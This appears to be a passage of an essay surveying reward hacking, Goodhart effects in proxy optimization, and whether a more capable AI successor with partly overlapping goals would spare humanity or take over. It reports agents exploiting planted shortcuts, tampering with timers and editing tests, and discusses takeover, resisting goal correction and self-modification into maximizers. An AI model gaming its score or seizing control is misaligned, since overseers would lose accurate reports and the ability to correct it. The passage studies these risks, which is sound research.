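Experiments can test a small version of the problem, because AI developers often optimize a model for a score that stands in for what they want. The developers' real aim corresponds to the predecessor's utility, and the model before optimization is the baseline.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer legal questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the answers were longer, cited more sources and sounded more like a lawyer's. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and only 4 right that it had got wrong. But this was a large mismatch, because the correlation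 between the proxy and the true reward stayed near zero during training.

The proxies in tests of AI agents are often closer to the real aim. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. An agent can raise its public score by taking a shortcut, but the real aim is to do well on data it hasn't seen. On tasks scored by accuracy, a judge classified 135 of 824 runs as reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited a flaw in the score. In those runs, the public score was typically 25 percentage points higher than the score on unseen data. In the other 689, the typical gap was half a point. The public score was imperfect in every run, but in most of them this did little harm.

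Gaps like these can have innocent explanations, such as harder questions in the hidden test. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, corrects for this on one task by comparing the agents' designs for a concrete building with the best-known designs. The agents' scores fell by 0.107 more than those of the best-known designs between the visible and hidden tests, but about half of that excess was related to the size of the buildings. In five of the seven tasks where visible scores were the worst guide to hidden ones, the main failure was that the agent hadn't tested its work on cases like the hidden ones, which suggests carelessness more than a wrong goal. *SpecBench* (2026) defines reward hacking more strictly, as improving the public score without improving the private one.

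Training can also make exploitation more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it with more reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive evidence from one family of models. It also advises against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, since an agent editing its own test is very different from one neglecting a quality nobody measured.

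Sometimes a proxy score rises a lot without doing any harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an automatic search for better prompts that raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the vocabulary of good explanations but identified defects no more precisely than before. The paper also notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant scores every answer wrongly but still ranks them all correctly, so using it to choose between answers does no harm.

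### How much optimization a proxy can stand

Aouad and colleagues measured how much a better proxy helps. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, to supply the "true" reward. As proxies, they trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. For each prompt, they generated up to 8,192 answers, picked the one the proxy scored highest and checked its true reward.

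This method is called best-of-$N$, and choosing from more answers means optimizing harder. Researchers measure the pressure by the KL divergence, which is how far the selected answers differ statistically from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-$N$ it is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, using natural logarithms. In the theory that Aouad and colleagues developed, the gain in true reward can't exceed roughly

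$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among ordinary answers, $K$ is the divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, the data can't support any more optimization.

More data therefore helps, but slowly. If $p$ is 1 and the gain is proportional to this limit, doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. In the experiments, $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the highest true reward grew about as the theory predicted. With the smallest proxies, growth proportional to $\log M$ fitted almost as well as growth proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, but growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

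In the theoretical model, the proxy is each answer's expected true reward given the data, so optimizing it harder eventually stops helping but does no harm on average. Real proxies can do harm because they are systematically wrong about the answers that optimization favours. The law describes only the peak in true reward, not how far it falls afterwards.

In an older experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the true reward, and used reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters as proxies. As they optimized harder, the proxy score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. They wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, set the starting model's reward to zero and fitted a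 formula for each method. The last two columns are calculated from these formulas.

| Method | True reward | Distance at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$N$ | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $\alpha/2\beta$ | 2 times the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | about 2.7 times the peak distance |

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and larger proxies had a lower $\beta$, so true reward fell more slowly. Beyond the distance in the last column, the optimized model is worse than the one the developers started with. Reaching that distance with best-of-$N$ can take a lot of optimization. If true reward peaked when choosing from 32 answers, the formula predicts that the gain would be gone at about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to 1,000 answers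 and then found that it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

They thought the fall happened mainly because the proxies had learned rules that held only for ordinary answers. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that don't use a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem with those methods. Developers can retrain the reward model with new human feedback, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, this slows the problem down by less each time.

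Gao and colleagues also compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy. Both models reached their highest true reward at almost the same divergence, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy's mistakes noticeably sooner. The gap between proxy score and true reward was about the same for both. This counts against the idea that greater capability always makes a mismatch worse, but they tried only two sizes.

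### Why rare, extreme errors matter

Whether hard optimization helps depends a lot on how a proxy's errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wrote the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Stock market returns are a common example. Extreme values are much rarer in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution.

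Heavy-tailed errors in a proxy score let a model raise that score greatly while hardly changing its behaviour. Suppose the probability of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. If the model changes its answers so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a hundred answers instead of once in a million, its average proxy score rises by about 20, and its KL divergence from its original behaviour is only about 0.08. If errors above a million occur once in 100,000 answers, the average rises by the same 20, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. With normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence that small could raise the average error by at most 0.017.

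Penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behaviour may not work. The model can look almost unchanged and score far better, even though nearly all of its answers are no better or worse than before. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the extreme case, in which the proxy score rises without limit while true utility ends up no better than it started. Despite the name, a successor like that would only fail to improve on the baseline.

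If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty lets true utility rise without limit, provided it has no maximum. For example, if $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy is an increase in true utility. Choosing by the proxy then gives 71% of the gain that equally strict selection by true utility would give. This share equals the correlation between the proxy and true utility, and it stays the same however hard the successor optimizes.

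Outside such well-behaved cases, a high correlation is much less reassuring. Suppose true utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a proxy equals it except on one answer in a million, which is worth −10 but scores +10. The correlation is 0.9998. The table shows the results of always choosing the highest-scoring answer.

| Number of answers to choose from | Chance that a bad one is chosen | Average true utility |
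|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −4.5 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | −10.0 |

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan have studied correlated proxies like this. According to Kwa and colleagues, the three showed in 2024 that penalizing changes in an agent's actions can be ineffective, and proposed penalizing changes in the states it visits. A small change in steering can put a car in a very different place, so the two penalties can differ a lot. Kwa and colleagues add that KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy-tailed errors even when developers apply it to states.

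Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which kind of errors real proxies make. Most of the scores looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, though one set of scores for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an extremely high score. The best they found was so unlikely to occur naturally that using it in 1% of answers would produce a divergence of more than 13, while raising the average score by only about 0.026.

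These results seem to conflict with the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that the errors aren't independent of true utility. Answers with large errors may have features that people dislike, so selecting for error would also select for bad answers. Without independence, a proxy can be a poor thing to maximize even if its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility. In Kwa and colleagues' example, errors occur only when true utility is between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from those mediocre outcomes, so extreme optimization leaves true utility no higher than 1.

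### What changes with a far stronger successor

In the experiments, even the proxies that eventually did harm often helped first. This is enough to reject the claim that any mismatch ruins everything, but it also shows that early improvement doesn't guarantee safety.

Extending the curves to a successor that could take over from humanity would be a mistake. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down once models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were not. Newer models have come closer to this. *EvalSafetyGap* mentions cases, reported by the evaluation group METR, in which leading models used cached answers or tampered with the timer that measured their performance. A model that can change how its score is calculated can introduce new errors into the proxy as well as exploit existing ones.

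The experiments also limit how bad the outcome can be. A language model that optimizes the wrong score writes a poor answer, and its developers can discard the answer and change the score. Marklund and colleagues similarly say that most earlier examples of reward hacking were benign and that developers could usually fix them by modifying the objective. A successor in control of the future could do far more damage, and might prevent anyone from correcting its goals.

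The experiments also don't provide a probability to compare with the break-even threshold. About 16% of the *BAITBENCH* runs on tasks scored by accuracy involved reward hacking, but the researchers had planted the shortcuts. The share of real successors with harmful goals could be much higher or lower.

Rare errors are the hardest to rule out. Kwa and colleagues examined 30,000 random texts for each of their two reward models, far too few to rule out an error that occurs once in a billion texts. A successor that could search a trillion possibilities would almost certainly find such an error.

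## Successors whose goals partly overlap with the predecessor's

A woman who inherits her father's bird reserve might love birds as much as he did but also want to build golf courses. If she has far more land and money than he had, the birds could end up much better off or with nothing, depending on how she divides her resources and whether the two goals conflict.

The successor has $R$ units of resources. It spends $x$ of them on the predecessor's goal, $U$, and the remaining $R - x$ on its other goal, $W$. The same mathematics applies if the predecessor is humanity and the successor is an AI.

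### Three ways to divide the resources

Suppose the successor gives weight $w$ to $U$ and $1-w$ to $W$, and each extra unit of resources does as much for a goal as the one before. The successor then maximizes

$$w x + (1-w)(R-x)$$

Moving one unit from $W$ to $U$ gains $w$ and loses $1-w$, so the successor spends everything on $U$ if $w$ is above one half and nothing on $U$ if it is below. A successor with $w = 0.51$ behaves exactly like a faithful one, while a successor with $w = 0.49$ behaves as if it had never cared about $U$. Giving the second successor more resources doesn't help, because they all go to $W$.

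Usually the tenth golf course is worth less than the first. Logarithms are one way to represent these diminishing returns:

$$w \ln x + (1-w) \ln (R-x)$$

At the best division, the last unit spent on each goal adds the same amount. That means $w/x = (1-w)/(R-x)$, which gives $x = wR$, so each goal gets a share equal to its weight. If $w = 0.1$ and the successor has 1,000 times the predecessor's resources, $U$ gets 100 times the resources it had. With that many resources, the predecessor gains from replacement whenever $w$ is above 0.001, as long as pursuing $W$ does no harm.

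But logarithms are a generous assumption. Suppose instead that value grows as a power of resources. With a power of 0.9, for example, doubling the resources raises value by 87%, which is close to linear. The table shows the share that $U$ gets.

| How value grows with resources | Share when $w = 0.49$ | Share when $w = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 49% | 10% |
| Square root | 48% | 1.2% |
| Power of 0.9 | 40% | 3 parts in 10 billion |
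| Power of 0.99 | 1.8% | practically nothing |
| Linear | 0 | 0 |

If the successor gives $U$ a weight of 0.1 and has 1,000 times the resources, $U$ still gets 12 times the resources it had before under the square root, but less than a millionth of them under the power of 0.9. So when a successor cares only slightly about its predecessor's goal, the predecessor can't expect much unless the successor's returns diminish steeply.

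The successor might also care about $U$ only up to a point. Suppose that $c$ units of resources satisfy its concern completely, and that it maximizes

$$\varepsilon \min\left(\frac{x}{c}, 1\right) + \frac{R-x}{R}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Funding $U$ in full adds $\varepsilon$ and takes away $c/R$, so the successor does it once $R$ exceeds $c/\varepsilon$. Say $c$ is 5 times the predecessor's resources and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. A successor with 4,000 times the predecessor's resources spends nothing on $U$, while one with 6,000 times spends the full 5. Greater capability has turned a worthless successor into a good one, though any further growth adds nothing for $U$.

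This result depends on dividing the second term by $R$, which means that the successor cares about the *fraction* of its resources that serve $W$. If it wants golf courses to cover the largest possible share of the galaxy, giving up one planet hardly matters. If it instead wants as many golf courses as possible, the second term becomes $R - x$, and giving up a planet loses the same number of courses however many it already has. The successor then devotes resources to $U$ only if $\varepsilon$ is greater than $c$, whatever the size of $R$. For any single value of $R$, both formulas can describe the same behaviour if we adjust $\varepsilon$, so they differ only in what they predict as $R$ increases.

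### A small addition to a strong goal

The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* describes a different kind of overlap, in which the successor cares fully about $U$ and the other goal is minor. It mainly claims that human values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once the definition is right.

In one toy model, $U$ equals the lowest of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, so a world scores well only if it has plenty of each. Let $V$ be the same function with autonomy left out. A successor that maximizes $V$ has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so its world is probably worth zero by $U$. Leaving out one component in a hundred is a small error in the definition, but it produces a utility function very far from the right one.

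Now keep $U$ complete and add any utility function $W$ whose values lie between 0 and 1. Let $a$ be the world that maximizes $W + U$, and $b$ the world that maximizes $U$ alone. Since the successor prefers $a$,

$$U(a) + W(a) \ge U(b) + W(b)$$

and since $W(a)$ can exceed $W(b)$ by at most 1, $U(a)$ is at most 1 below $U(b)$. If the best possible world is worth 100 by $U$, the successor retains at least 99% of the value, whatever $W$ is.

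The guarantee is empty if the best possible world is worth only 1. It is also nearly useless for a successor that cares about $U$ only slightly, since one that maximizes $W + 0.001U$ could lose up to 1,000 units of $U$. The argument is therefore reassuring mainly when the successor keeps its predecessor's goals and adds a minor one of its own.

One commenter thought the conclusion amounted to saying that a system which optimizes for certain things will reliably optimize for them, and that the hard part is building one that optimizes for what we want. That seems fair, though the theorem also implies that the builders needn't remove every unwanted goal, as long as those goals are small and bounded.

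Another commenter objected to defining $U$ as the lowest component, because a successor might then refuse to multiply 999 components by a thousand if the remaining one would fall by 0.001%. Strictly, it would refuse only if that component was already the lowest or would become so. But a successor that maximizes the lowest component tends to keep them all level, so the problem could come up often. The proof about $W + U$ works for any $U$ with a best world.

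### Goals that compete and goals that don't

So far, every unit used for $W$ has been unavailable for $U$. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) examined this case with a robot that moves between squares. One possible reward function gives reward for every turn in the left square, and the other for every turn in the right square. The robot can't determine which is correct, so its best policy is to go to the square with the more probable reward and stay there forever. The same calculation applies to a successor with two weighted goals.

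Armstrong pointed out that if each reward function was equally likely to be the more probable one, this policy had the higher expected value in advance under both. Half a chance of everything is as good as a certain half, and moving back and forth between the squares wastes turns. He thought people fear such outcomes because their own values aren't linear. To them, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. When he gave the rewards very mildly diminishing returns, the robot's best policy was to keep returning to both squares forever. This result may call for some caution because, as the table of shares shows, a successor can return to a goal forever and still give it very little.

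Goals that are easy to achieve also get resources out of proportion to their weight. If a unit of resources produces ten times as much $W$ as $U$, then in the linear case $U$ needs a weight above 91% to get anything. With logarithms, $U$ still gets a share equal to its weight. Armstrong proposes rescaling the goals so that easy ones don't dominate, but this introduces small distortions.

A successor may also be able to serve both goals with the same resources. Here are three things the daughter could do with a piece of land:

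| Use of the land | Value for birds | Value for golf |
|---|---|---|
| Bird reserve | 100 | 0 |
| Ordinary golf course | 0 | 100 |
| Golf course with ponds and woodland | 80 | 70 |

Even if her goals are linear, she chooses the ponds and woodland whenever her weight on birds is between 27% and 78%. Shifting that weight from 51% to 49% doesn't change her choice, and the birds keep 80% of what they would have had under a faithful successor. Armstrong likewise found that when a shared option offered large gains on the reward functions, the robot chose it even if one of the functions was considerably less probable.

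At the other extreme, what is good for one goal can be bad for the other. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a utility function. This changes the description by about one bit but produces the worst outcome the optimizer can reach. If $W$ is $-U$, the successor maximizes $wU - (1-w)U$, or $(2w-1)U$, so it brings about the predecessor's favourite world when $w$ is 0.51 and its least favourite when $w$ is 0.49. Complete opposition is probably rare, but Armstrong mentions a real conflict between creating as many flourishing lives as possible and the negative utilitarian goal of reducing suffering.

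### Value as a by-product

A successor might produce what its predecessor values without caring about it. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* pointed out that the modern world makes a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it. Autonomy might likewise survive under a successor that had no concept of it. The reply was that most things nobody wants don't get produced as by-products. Industry mass-produces only a few of the molecules that could exist.

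The commenter also suspected that people value autonomy mainly because it helps them get other things. If so, leaving it out of a successor's goals does no harm, because a successor that shares those other goals will protect autonomy as long as it is useful. Another commenter, a libertarian, replied that some people value autonomy for its own sake. The argument works only for things the predecessor wants purely as a means to other goals, and only if the successor shares those goals.

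If the successor doesn't value the predecessor for its own sake, the predecessor's survival depends on being useful, and that usefulness tends to end as the successor becomes more capable. Soares made this point in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where humanity is the predecessor and an AI is the successor. The number of horses fell dramatically after people invented the car, and many of the remaining horses exist because some people like having them around. Soares thinks cows are still common partly because nobody can yet take a cow's matter apart and reassemble it into something more useful.

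Trade doesn't remove this problem. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently. But Yudkowsky noted in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the law doesn't guarantee that a horse's work will cover the cost of its hay. The owner may gain more by using the pasture for something else.

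### Whether an AI would spare people it cared about slightly

Yudkowsky was answering people who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would be like Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Yudkowsky argued that Arnault would not give away even $77 for a purpose that doesn't interest him. In the formula for limited care, this is the case where $\varepsilon$ is zero, so $R$ makes no difference.

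Commenters thought Yudkowsky's Arnault example counted against his argument, because Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. Anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for others would have been right. One commenter added that Arnault can't give $77 to everyone who might ask, whereas an AI would only have to spare one Earth. These replies don't refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim, since a gift to one charity doesn't pay for everything else that costs $77. But they show why it matters whether the AI cares a little or not at all.

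Soares had also argued only that an AI *indifferent* to people would kill them. He said that even if the AI didn't take the energy in living things, Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the Sun. He added that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so the AI would have a reason to get rid of them. Carl Shulman replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

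Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought Soares had left out the most important question. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping Earth livable would delay its expansion by more like a month than a year. Sparing humans would lose the AI so little that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano thought minds usually end up with messy preferences, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilization that created it.

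If Christiano's guess of a billionth is right, and the AI cares about the fraction of its resources that serve its other goals, any $\varepsilon$ above a billionth is enough to save humanity. But an AI that counts what it produces in absolute terms might never give up those resources. One commenter described an AI willing to spend $1 on a person's survival in an economy that was rapidly taking the Earth apart. Air, food and a place to live would cost more than that by then, so the person would die.

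An impatient AI could also lose more by being kind. If it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay loses it about 0.08% of the total value of its future. This is around 800,000 times a billionth, so its concern for people would have to be that much stronger to outweigh the loss.

Christiano still thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, with a probability closer to 50% than to 99%. He considered indifference a less likely cause than war between AIs, a weak AI that had to fight its way to power, or an AI with other goals that conflicted with human survival. Another commenter gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to perhaps 20%. These are rough guesses, and nobody has measured how much an AI with that much power would care about people.

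People are the main evidence that intelligent minds care about weaker ones. Christiano has argued that humans spend well over a millionth of their resources on respecting the preferences of weak creatures, and that developers train AIs to imitate people and to behave kindly. But people spend much more on eating animals than on protecting them. A small preference in favour of a creature doesn't help it if a larger preference conflicts with it.

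### Care for a distorted version of people

In his reply to Christiano, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He didn't think this would save us, because the AI might replace people with an optimized facsimile. Similarly, he argued, humans who set out to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and the result could be very different from the nature they started with.

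Yudkowsky and Soares developed the reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that giving an AI part of human values is not the same as giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI might spend a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want" and still misunderstand the phrase. It might grant every wish, so that humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for its destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them because they are the most numerous animals.

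The formulas for dividing resources assume that whatever the successor spends on $U$ serves $U$. If the successor instead cares about a distorted version of $U$, the predecessor gets only part of the value of an already small share, and even a slight distortion can lose much of that value. A larger share may not help, since the successor could use it to pursue the distorted version more thoroughly.

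Christiano has replied to this kind of objection that if most people tried to help a creature and saw that it hated the help, they would try something else. They wouldn't need a complete theory of its values to notice that it didn't want to die. Soares answered that people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Still, the discussion moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep people and change them instead of killing them. Christiano's reply seems strongest for an AI that cares about what people ask for, and weaker for one that likes humans as a kind of object and has its own idea of how they should be.

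An AI that cares about people in the wrong way could also be worse than an indifferent one. If it wanted people to exist but didn't care how they felt, it might keep them alive and miserable, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that people who expect AIs to keep humans alive rarely mention this risk. Because of it, adding some overlap to a successor's goals can make the outcome worse, even worse than having no successor.

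According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, AIs that care at least slightly about human welfare might let people live well on a tiny part of the available resources, but never give them back control of the future. Even a billionth of what a faithful successor would have achieved could match what humanity would get without a successor, if that faithful successor was capable enough and people don't see losing control as bad in itself.

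Yudkowsky and Soares would still call it a tragedy on a cosmic scale if a successor left humanity only a small allotment, because humanity could have filled the stars. Shulman thinks most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the stars. Soares suspects they would change their minds if they thought about it longer. If Shulman is right, a small allotment could give people most of what they want, as it could for any predecessor with limited goals.

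## Predecessors whose goals are bounded or can be fully satisfied

A couple who want only a house, a garden and time with their grandchildren would lose very little if a successor left them those things and took the rest of the universe. They would also be foolish to risk the house for a chance at a thousand houses. Limited goals make a predecessor easier to satisfy but less willing to gamble, so they can be a reason for or against replacement.

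### How diminishing returns change the gamble

Suppose the predecessor has 9 units of resources to spend on its goals, and a successor would have 9,000. If the predecessor knows exactly what the successor will do, it only has to check whether more than 9 of the successor's units, or 0.1%, will go to the predecessor's goals. It doesn't matter how quickly returns diminish, because ten units are better than nine even if the tenth adds hardly anything.

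Suppose the successor is either faithful, or divergent and leaves nothing of value. The break-even probability that it is faithful is the utility of 9 units divided by the utility of 9,000, which depends heavily on the shape of the utility function.

| Utility of $R$ units | Carrying on | Faithful successor | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | 9 | 9,000 | 0.1% |
| $\sqrt{R}$ | 3 | 94.9 | 3.2% |
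| $\ln(R+1)$ | 2.30 | 9.11 | 25% |
| $R/(R+1)$ | 0.9 | 0.9999 | 90% |

Only the last function is bounded. It approaches 1 without reaching it, and the predecessor already has 90% of the utility it could ever have. A successor with nine billion units would hardly be more attractive than one with 9,000. A predecessor with 1 unit is halfway to the maximum, so it should accept any chance of a faithful successor above 50%. One with 99 units should require a 99% chance, because it could gain at most 1% of the maximum utility and could lose the 99% it already has.

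The bound makes a divergent successor less bad if it would leave something behind. If it would leave 100 units, that outcome is 1% as valuable as a faithful successor's under linear utility, but 99% as valuable under $R/(R+1)$. Leaving 8 units instead of none lowers the bounded predecessor's break-even probability from 90% to 10%.

A lower bound on utility also makes the gamble more attractive, because it limits how bad the outcome can be. If a divergent successor would leave the bounded predecessor with a utility of −9, the threshold is 99%. If the predecessor's utility can't fall below −1, the threshold is 95%.

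In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studied a choice like this for humanity. He imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year people use it, with a 1% chance each year that it ends human existence. He concluded that people should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. For the average American, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

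With logarithmic utility, which has no upper bound, the value of life rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years. By then, consumption would be 55 times higher, and they would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. With two bounded utility functions that economists commonly use, they should stop after 4.5 or 2.4 years, at a total risk of 4% or 2%. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all under any of the three functions.

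Even infinite consumption would not change this result much. On Jones's figures for the less sharply curved of the two bounded functions, life today is worth 6 and life with infinite consumption 7, so getting infinite consumption immediately would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Poorer people have more to gain, so under the same function, someone who consumes half the American average should use the AI for about 11 years and accept a risk of about 11%.

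The exception is an AI that makes people live longer. Jones points out that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so diminishing returns to consumption don't apply to them. Bostrom could likewise arrive at a tolerable risk of 97% because he counted years of life and weighted each year equally.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* took the result to mean that people who don't care much about enormously wonderful or terrible futures won't give up much to achieve or avoid them. That is roughly right, but it isn't obvious in advance that switching from one standard utility function to another would lower the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%.

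### What AIs do with the same kind of choice

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research group Forethought, proposes using this effect to make AIs safer by training them to value wealth of $w$ dollars at roughly $1 - e^{-0.01w}$. Such an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe, so people could pay it a small wage not to rebel, even if its other goals were wrong.

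Current AIs seem to be becoming less risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 treated it as worth about 9.5, which counts as neutral on their scale. Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the newest models and remained more cautious. The bets all had even odds, so the results are only weak evidence of how a model would treat a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

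Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that someone may take a small sure sum because they dislike risk or because they have no use for a large one, and the paper's tests don't distinguish between these reasons. The difference would matter if a predecessor knew its successor would leave it a large amount. The predecessor should be delighted if it merely dislikes risk, but indifferent if it has no use for more.

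Developers may be able to choose whether an AI is risk-averse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training a model's character can make it risk-averse in situations unlike those in its training, at least for models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether the resulting preferences are coherent.

### Goals that can be finished

A bounded utility function need not belong to an agent that ever has enough. With $R/(R+1)$, another unit is always worth having. A satiable goal is one that a limited amount of resources satisfies completely, such as

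$$\min\left(\frac{R}{10}, 1\right)$$

where ten units are enough and an eleventh adds nothing.

A predecessor whose goals are satisfied can still lose what it has to a successor. If it has 9 of the 10 units it needs, its break-even probability is again 90%. If it has all 10, it can't gain anything from a successor and could lose everything, so it should refuse any gamble. The danger disappears only if the successor can't take what the predecessor has, or has no reason to.

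Someone who wanted to climb Everest and has done it can't lose that achievement, whoever runs the world afterwards. A goal with a deadline is similar. Carlsmith's example in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* is an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world won't help it if that takes longer than five minutes. Similarly, a predecessor that cares only about the next five minutes loses nothing if a successor takes over tomorrow.

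Most people want things that a successor could undo, such as their children being happy and their forests staying standing. It is difficult to keep a more capable successor from interfering, so these goals are safest if they depend on things the successor hardly needs. For example, a monastery on a bare rock may be left in peace because nobody else wants the rock.

A predecessor that needs little could still lose what it needs, because the successor may want the same things, such as the sunlight that keeps Earth from freezing. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that an AI might want even small amounts of extra energy because it could then start expanding slightly sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range forever.

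Carlsmith considered whether an AI would try to take over from humans if it got 99% of its possible utility from a very small amount of resources and needed "the galaxies" only for the last 1%. If humans let it have that small amount, and it would lose everything in a failed attempt, it would have to be more than 99% sure of success for trying to be worthwhile. But he noted that if takeover were easy enough, the last 1% might be reason enough to try.

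A predecessor that needs only a small amount of resources would hardly care who owned the galaxies. If a divergent successor left it that amount, the predecessor would lose at most 1% of its possible utility. If a divergent successor would take that too, the predecessor could lose everything, and it should accept the gamble only if the successor was at least 99% likely to be faithful.

### Why having enough may not make an agent stop

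AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mentions easily satiable goals as an exception to the rule that utility maximizers want to control everything. Bostrom described a case where this exception fails, in which an AI's only task is to make at least one paperclip. The AI can never be completely certain that it has made one. Its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded, so raising this from 99.9% to 99.99% is still an improvement. It therefore takes over the world to check and recheck, and to make spare paperclips.

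Carlsmith thinks this silly example shows how easy takeover would have to be for the AI to attempt it. Takeover looks much worse if it has even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed. An AI that is already 99.9% sure of having its paperclip can gain at most a tenth of a percentage point, so it shouldn't accept a risk greater than that. Other goals could also hold it back. Someone who wanted to make one paperclip and spend the week with their family wouldn't leave home for a month to conquer the world.

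A satisfied predecessor may also want a successor because it wants to be certain of keeping what it has. Suppose the predecessor has a 70% chance of protecting this on its own, while a faithful successor would certainly protect it and a divergent one would destroy it. Creating a successor then improves the odds only if the successor is more than 70% likely to be faithful. A predecessor that is already confident of defending itself has little to gain from a successor's protection.

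A satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a target, might avoid endless checking. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes one that values each paperclip equally and has a target of 9. It reaches that target once it is 90% sure it has made ten, so it doesn't keep counting them.

Armstrong argued that if a satisficer can rewrite itself, turning into a maximizer is an easy way to reach its target. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so on average it does at least as well as a satisficer with the same goal. Nothing in the satisficer's design gives it a reason not to make the change.

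A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would wait for the 10, so its expected total would be 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

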